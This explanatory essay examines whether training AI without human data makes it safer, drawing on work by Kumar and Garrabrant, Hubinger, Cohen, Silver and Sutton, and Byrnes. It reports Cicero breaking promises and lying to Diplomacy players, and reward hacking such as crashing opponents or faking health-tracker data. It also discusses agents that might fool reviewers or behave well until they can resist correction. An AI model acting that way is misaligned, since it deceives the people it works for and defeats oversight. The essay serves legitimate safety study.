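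RL can also change a model differently on easy and hard problems. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained small models on puzzles that require a sequence of moves. On easy puzzles, RL mostly made correct moves more likely. On harder ones, it led the model to correct moves it had hardly ever chosen before, but it also made wrong moves more likely. Someone who had tested the model only on easy puzzles would not have expected those more confident mistakes.

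### Predictable to partners and to opponents

In *matching pennies*, two players each show heads or tails at the same time. The first player wins a point from the second if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. Suppose the second player shows heads 70% of the time. The first player can then show heads every time and win an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per round. More generally, if the first player predicts the second's coin correctly with probability q, the first player wins an average of 2q − 1 points per round. The second player can rule out such losses only by choosing heads or tails at random with equal probability, which keeps q at 0.5.

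Suppose instead that both players win a point when the coins match and both lose one when they differ. The average result is again 2q − 1, but both players receive it, so the random policy that was perfect against an opponent now averages zero points. A partner who shows heads 70% of the time earns each player an average of 0.4 points, and one who always shows heads earns each a full point.

An opponent can exploit people even if they play heads and tails equally often. If they switch sides after 60% of rounds, an opponent who always expects a switch wins an average of 0.2 points per round. A clone that can see the previous round would copy this habit, and an anchor would help to preserve it. Recent history also helps with prediction in real games, where adding the last 20 moves raised *Otter*'s accuracy by 5.2 percentage points.

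Many policies will operate around both partners and opponents, so developers have to decide which parts of a policy's behaviour should be predictable. A security robot could choose its patrol route at random, so that burglars cannot plan around it, and still stop whenever a person steps in front of it.

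## Can leaving out human data make a system safer?

A system that has learned nothing about people is less able to deceive them, so leaving out human data can make it safer while it works on problems that don't involve people. Once it deals with people, it can learn about them by trial and error, and it starts without the human habits that imitation would have given it. Researchers disagree about which danger is greater. Most of their arguments concern systems much more capable than the driving, robot and game-playing policies tested so far.

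### Why a good model of people might be dangerous

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant set out the case for avoiding human data. Kumar worked at DeepMind and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They wrote about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. They use *human model* to mean anything in such a system that predicts what people do, want or approve of. Examples include a behaviour clone and a reward model trained on human ratings.

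Their main worry is that a system's work is harder to check if the system models humans. Suppose engineers ask an AGI to design a city's transit network. They test it on invented cities, and its designs look sensible and come with good arguments. If the system knows a lot about transport and little about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also knows what impresses engineers, it may have found a design that only looks good, since that can be easier than finding one that is good.

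Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the system's designs are good, and reviewers approve 95% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved design is then good 97% of the time. If the system learns what reviewers look for, and they start approving 90% of its bad designs, that figure falls to 81%. The reviewers are as careful as before, but their review has become almost worthless because 80% of the designs are good before any review.

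A milder version of the problem remains without human models. Developers who rework a system whenever they spot a flaw tend to end up with flaws they can't spot. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker because it acts only when people review the system, whereas a system with a human model can compare every candidate design with its prediction of what reviewers will approve.

They also argue that programming errors do more harm when a system contains information about what people care about. In their toy example, a bug reverses the sign of the objective. A puzzle-solving program with this bug would be useless, but a program built to satisfy human preferences would work against them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a small real case, in which a bug reversed the reward while a language model was learning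 from human ratings. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write it in fluent English.

A system that already has a wrong goal could use a model of humans to work out which mistakes people make and which loopholes they overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant think only a small design change separates a system that models people accurately from one that manipulates them. An outsider might control even a system with the right goals by threatening the people it cares about.

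These worries apply more to some kinds of human data than to others. A language model's training text contains a great deal about how to persuade people, while thirty minutes of recorded steering and braking, like the data behind Cornelisse's anchor, contain almost nothing. Kumar and Garrabrant similarly expect an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video.

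### Keeping a system to technical subjects

Evan Hubinger described a way to act on this advice in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Under the proposal, called *STEM AI*, developers would train a model only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also examine the network's internal workings to check that it was not reasoning about anything else.

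The proposal depends on three assumptions, each open to challenge: a system needs to know about people to deceive them, technical training won't teach it much about people, and a system trained this way will still be useful.

A system can learn to exploit an opponent without human data, as the attackers that beat KataGo did by playing against it many times. A STEM AI would be kept from practising against people in this way, so its safety depends on isolation as well as on its training data. Hubinger also doubts that the training objective itself is safe. The best possible problem-solver might still try to gain resources or avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any problem. The hope is that a system that knows little about people would be less able to do this by deceiving them.

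Technical problems also contain information about people. Transit networks serve human passengers, so it is hard even to state a transit problem without describing them. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that abstract puzzles carry information about whoever designed them.

They also acknowledge that leaving out human data may make a system less useful. Even if a system masters theorem-proving or building objects atom by atom, people still have to use these abilities to create a better future, because a powerful tool that contains no human values does not do that by itself. People would also have to translate every task into a precise objective, and such objectives tend to leave out things that people care about, as the traffic reward did when cars learned to block the on-ramps. For some tasks, copying part of human thinking may be the best way to get good results.

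Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in a conversation with Garrabrant. People may need to oversee how a system reasons as well as what it produces, and a system trained under such oversight will learn about its overseers to satisfy them. Avoiding human models would therefore mean giving up a kind of oversight that could make the system much safer. In the transit example, reviewers might approve fewer bad designs if they could inspect the reasoning behind them, but training the system to pass that inspection would teach it about the reviewers.

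Garrabrant replied that manipulation and poorly supervised reasoning are separate risks that both deserve work, and that far fewer people were working on avoiding human models. Shah thought it much less likely that any plan with very little human modelling would succeed, and wanted more work on oversight. But Shah agreed that steering AI towards tasks such as physics and engineering, and away from sales and marketing, would help.

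Kumar and Garrabrant advise developers to decide early whether human models are a good idea, then either make them very accurate or leave them out completely. This is a reason to be wary of a compromise in which a system knows people well enough to influence them but has only a rough idea of what they want.

### Imitation as a safety method

Michael Cohen, who later led the work on KL budgets described earlier, made the opposite proposal in *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019). Developers would put a group of people in a house with a computer, show them pictures, videos and other material, and record what they typed in response. They would then train a program to predict the typing, freeze it, and run many copies of it much faster than people can think. Cohen asked whether enough copies could stop anyone from building a dangerous AGI.

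Copies of people should be safe because they would behave much as those people did, and developers could choose to copy happy people who sincerely try to follow instructions. Plain imitation also involves no reward for a program to exploit. The imitation need not be perfect, because a model that was completely indifferent to human life would be a wildly inaccurate copy of a person, and Cohen does not expect small or moderate errors to cause a catastrophe.

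David Krueger had raised a doubt about this in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* and explained it further in reply to Cohen. To predict people, a network has to represent the fact that they plan. But people plan with limited effort and rely on rules of thumb, and a network might learn to plan in general before it learns these limits. For a while it could then plan better than any person, with goals that only roughly match human ones. Researchers call it *mesa-optimisation* when training produces a network that itself pursues a goal, possibly not the intended one.

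Cohen replied that the recordings would quickly rule out such a planner, because the people in them don't try to take over the world. For example, suppose the program starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that the people are ordinary planners or that they are superhuman ones. If each recorded action is half as likely under the superhuman hypothesis as under the ordinary one, the odds against the superhuman hypothesis after 20 actions are about a million to one.

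Krueger called this a very good argument but was not sure it settled the matter. The argument describes an ideal learner that weighs every hypothesis against the data. Krueger expected neural networks to learn in jumps, first finding a general idea such as planning and later adding the human limits. The network could be dangerous in between.

Cohen's later theorem about imitators showed that the recordings also cannot rule out a planner that behaves normally until some new event. Reinforcement learning (RL) that starts from the imitator can exploit this gap, so the gap is a stronger objection to imitation followed by RL than to imitation alone.

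Other readers thought that safe imitation would take too many resources. One argued that a program that imitates people accurately enough to be as safe as a person is much harder to build than one that is merely capable. The imitator has to learn human quirks that don't help with the task, while an RL system needs to model people only as closely as its goal requires. A dangerous RL system might therefore be built first. Cohen answered that a system trying to take over the world would also need a good model of how people reason, to fool them. The critic was not convinced that killing everyone would require such an accurate model.

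Results from board games partly support the critic. AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best human players without training on any of their games, while the best programs for predicting human chess moves are still wrong about more than 40% of them. But in *StarCraft II*, the version of AlphaStar trained without human data was by far the weakest, so RL from scratch is not always quicker.

Even a perfect copy of a person would only be as safe as that person. People can behave badly in extreme or unfamiliar circumstances, and a group of fast copies with great power over the world would always be in such circumstances.

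### A negotiator trained on human conversations

Cicero, which Meta's AI researchers presented in 2022, is a practical test of both arguments. In the full version of Diplomacy, players negotiate in private before each set of moves, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. Cicero's language model learned to write messages from conversations in about 40,000 human games. Its strategy came from self-play and a search based on piKL, the human-anchored method that Diplodocus also used. Cicero based each message about strategy on a planned move for itself and one for the recipient. In 40 online games with 82 people, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game.

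Meta's team described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the people it talked to. Basing Cicero's messages on its planned moves should discourage lies about its next moves. But Cicero kept revising its plans during conversations, and nothing required it to keep its promises.

For *AI Deception* (2024), Peter Park and colleagues studied Cicero's game records and found that it had broken promises and misled other players. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to attack in the North Sea. It then promised to support England if anyone moved there. Once England trusted the promise, Cicero told Germany so. Cicero had agreed to the attack before it made the promise, so a change of plan cannot explain this case. In another game, a technical fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

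The two lies probably have different causes. The excuse about the phone call won Cicero nothing in the game, but a human player might write something like it, so it looks like imitation. The false promise to England had strategic value, and human players also make false promises to win. Imitation and the objective of winning could both have contributed to it, and Park's examples are not enough to separate their effects.

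*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), by Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues, makes Cicero's skill with people look less alarming. They ran two dozen games between people and Cicero, with more than 200 hours of human play, and analysed the messages as well as the moves. Cicero consistently outplayed the people, mostly through strategy, but was worse than they were at deceiving and persuading. This is compatible with what Park's team found, since Cicero could lie without being good at it.

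Cicero therefore supports part of the case against human models. Learning from human conversation gave it the means to mislead people, but it was not very persuasive, which suggests that a program can write fluent messages without a very good model of the people reading them. Its language model had 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, so its weakness at persuasion is weak evidence about newer models.

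Cicero also shows that imitating people does not guarantee honesty. It learned from people playing a game in which deception is normal, and it copied behaviour that suits that game. Cohen's plan instead depends on choosing demonstrators who behave as the developers want the system to.

Leaving out the human conversations would have prevented these lies, but only because Cicero could not have talked to anyone without them. It would not have prevented deception in general. Park and colleagues also discuss Pluribus, a poker program that learned to bluff by self-play without human games. Bluffing is legitimate in poker, but Pluribus shows that a system can learn to deceive without human examples when deception raises its score.

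### Learning mainly from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on RL, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitating people cannot take AI far beyond what people already know. They expect future agents to learn mostly from the results of their own actions. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind mathematics system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more through RL.

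A system can learn "mainly from experience" and still use human data, as AlphaProof did. The proposal also differs from STEM AI more than it seems to, because its agents would deal with people and the real world over months or years. They would have many chances to learn how people behave, even if nobody had trained them on human text.

Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from measurable results instead of human judgements made in advance. For example, a health agent might receive rewards based on a user's heart rate, sleep and activity. A neural network would combine such signals into a single reward, and the user's feedback would adjust the network when the results were not what the user wanted. A small amount of human feedback could then direct a large amount of learning.

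They present this as a safety advantage over a fixed reward. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips turns the Earth into paperclips. With an adjustable reward, signs of human concern could change the objective long before that. They also expect relying on real-world experience to slow progress, because a new drug, for example, still has to go through trials. They acknowledge that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, and that relying less on human data may make agents harder to understand.

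### Can feedback repair the reward?

Steven Byrnes, a research fellow at Astera who studies AI safety and the algorithms of the brain, replied that the proposal leaves the alignment problem unsolved. Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that experience will produce more capable agents than imitation can, but objects that choosing among many possible rewards does not help if all of them lead to dangerous behaviour when a very capable agent maximises them.

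For example, suppose the health agent's reward is w × steps + (1 − w) × sleep, with each scored out of 10, and the user's feedback adjusts w. Honest coaching earns 6 for steps and 7 for sleep, while faking the tracker's data earns 10 for both. Faking then gets the higher reward at every value of w.

Suppose the user's satisfaction now makes up half of the reward, and steps and sleep a quarter each. Honest coaching leaves the user satisfied at 9 out of 10, for a total reward of 7.75. If the user notices the fake data, satisfaction falls to 2 and the total is only 6. If the user doesn't notice, satisfaction stays at 9 and the total is 9.5. The feedback corrects only behavior the user can see, so it rewards the agent for learning what the user misses. The problem of unreliable audits recurs here even though the agent never trained on human data.

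A neural network could learn a much more flexible reward than this formula, and might learn to recognise fake data. But Byrnes argues in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (July 2026) that a program searching for the input that gives a trained network's highest output usually finds something strange that the network's training never covered. Byrnes compares this to paying a resourceful person for years to get high scores from a language model that acts as a judge. That person would probably become an expert at tricking the judge.

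The wider argument in Byrnes's July 2026 article covers any AGI that chooses its actions mainly by RL or by searching through possible plans. Developers have to write the reward as computer code, and the algorithm favours whatever scores well on that code, whether or not they intended it. In one case from Lehman's collection, a program evolved to play a form of tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board won by requesting moves so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed. A smarter system might understand what its developers meant, but nothing in the algorithm makes it act on that instead of the code.

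Today developers notice such behaviour, fix the reward and train again. Byrnes expects this to stop working once an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction. Such an agent would avoid a change to its reward that would interfere with its goal, perhaps by behaving well until people could no longer intervene. The tic-tac-toe program was harmless only because it could not affect anything outside the game.

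Byrnes accepts the objection that RL does not produce agents that care only about their reward. The CoinRun agents, for example, learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. But he thinks an agent with many goals, or with the wrong one, is still dangerous if none of its goals includes concern for people. Another objection is that laws and markets give AGIs a reason to cooperate with people. Byrnes thinks they will at first, but that AGIs may eventually become numerous and capable enough to do better without people.

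The evidence for these steps is uneven. Many experiments show RL exploiting faulty rewards, and in Pan's, larger networks sometimes did more harm this way. Laidlaw's experiments show that penalizing departures from an anchor policy can prevent the worst results. None of these policies hid its plans from its developers or resisted a change to its reward, so the part of the argument about such behavior rests on reasoning about more capable planners.

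Byrnes thinks most of this argument does not apply to today's large language models, because they still choose their actions mainly by imitating text that people wrote. If such a model seems kind, this is some evidence that it has picked up human kindness from its data. An agent trained purely by RL might behave the same way only because doing so currently earns the most reward. This newer version of the case for imitation weakens as developers rely more on RL to train language models.

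Byrnes leaves open the possibility of a safe RL agent. In this account, the human brain also chooses actions by RL and planning, yet most people care about others, so its built-in rewards must include something that produces compassion. Nobody knows how that part works, and Byrnes studies it in the hope of writing a similar reward for AI. This would be another way to learn from people, copying the source of their motives instead of their behaviour. Until someone finds a much better plan, Byrnes opposes building AGI with RL and search.

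### A company built on the idea

Silver left DeepMind and became a director of a new London company, Ineffable Intelligence, in January 2026. According to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026), the company is committed to using RL to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In April it raised $1.1 billion, the largest first funding round in Europe, at a valuation of $5 billion.

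Ineffable Intelligence's method sounds stricter than the one in Silver and Sutton's essay. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, the investment firm Sequoia, one of the company's backers, describes a "superlearner" that will discover all knowledge through its own experience, from basic movement to major intellectual breakthroughs. Sequoia says the system will use no pre-training or imitation and will learn from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it".

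That investor's summary of the plan leaves open the details that matter most for safety. If the artificial world contains no people and no human text, the system might learn little about human psychology at first, as Kumar and Garrabrant would want. But a system meant to discover all knowledge would eventually have to learn about people too. A reward written by its developers would then guide how it treated them, and it would have no human behaviour to fall back on. Silver has taken the danger seriously in public, and signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Byrnes has challenged him to publish the reward function, at least in outline, so that others can look for ways it could go wrong.

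Some of Ineffable's own staff have seen how much human data can help. Kahn reports that three of the six cofounders who joined in September, Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh, worked with Silver on AlphaStar, and that Oh will run RL at Ineffable. Human data guided AlphaStar's exploration. Without it, Ineffable will have to find another way to explore a much larger world, or design a world that starts with easier lessons.

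Byrnes's concern does not depend on whether this company succeeds. Byrnes's December 2026 review, *My AGI safety research*, keeps the view of the main threat that Byrnes has held since 2019, which is that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm centred on the brain's cortex that is different from large language models and more powerful. In the 2025 edition, Byrnes expects that someone will eventually work out how this algorithm functions or reinvent something similar, and that AGI and superintelligence will follow. On this view, good behaviour by systems that imitate people is little reassurance about those systems' possible successors.
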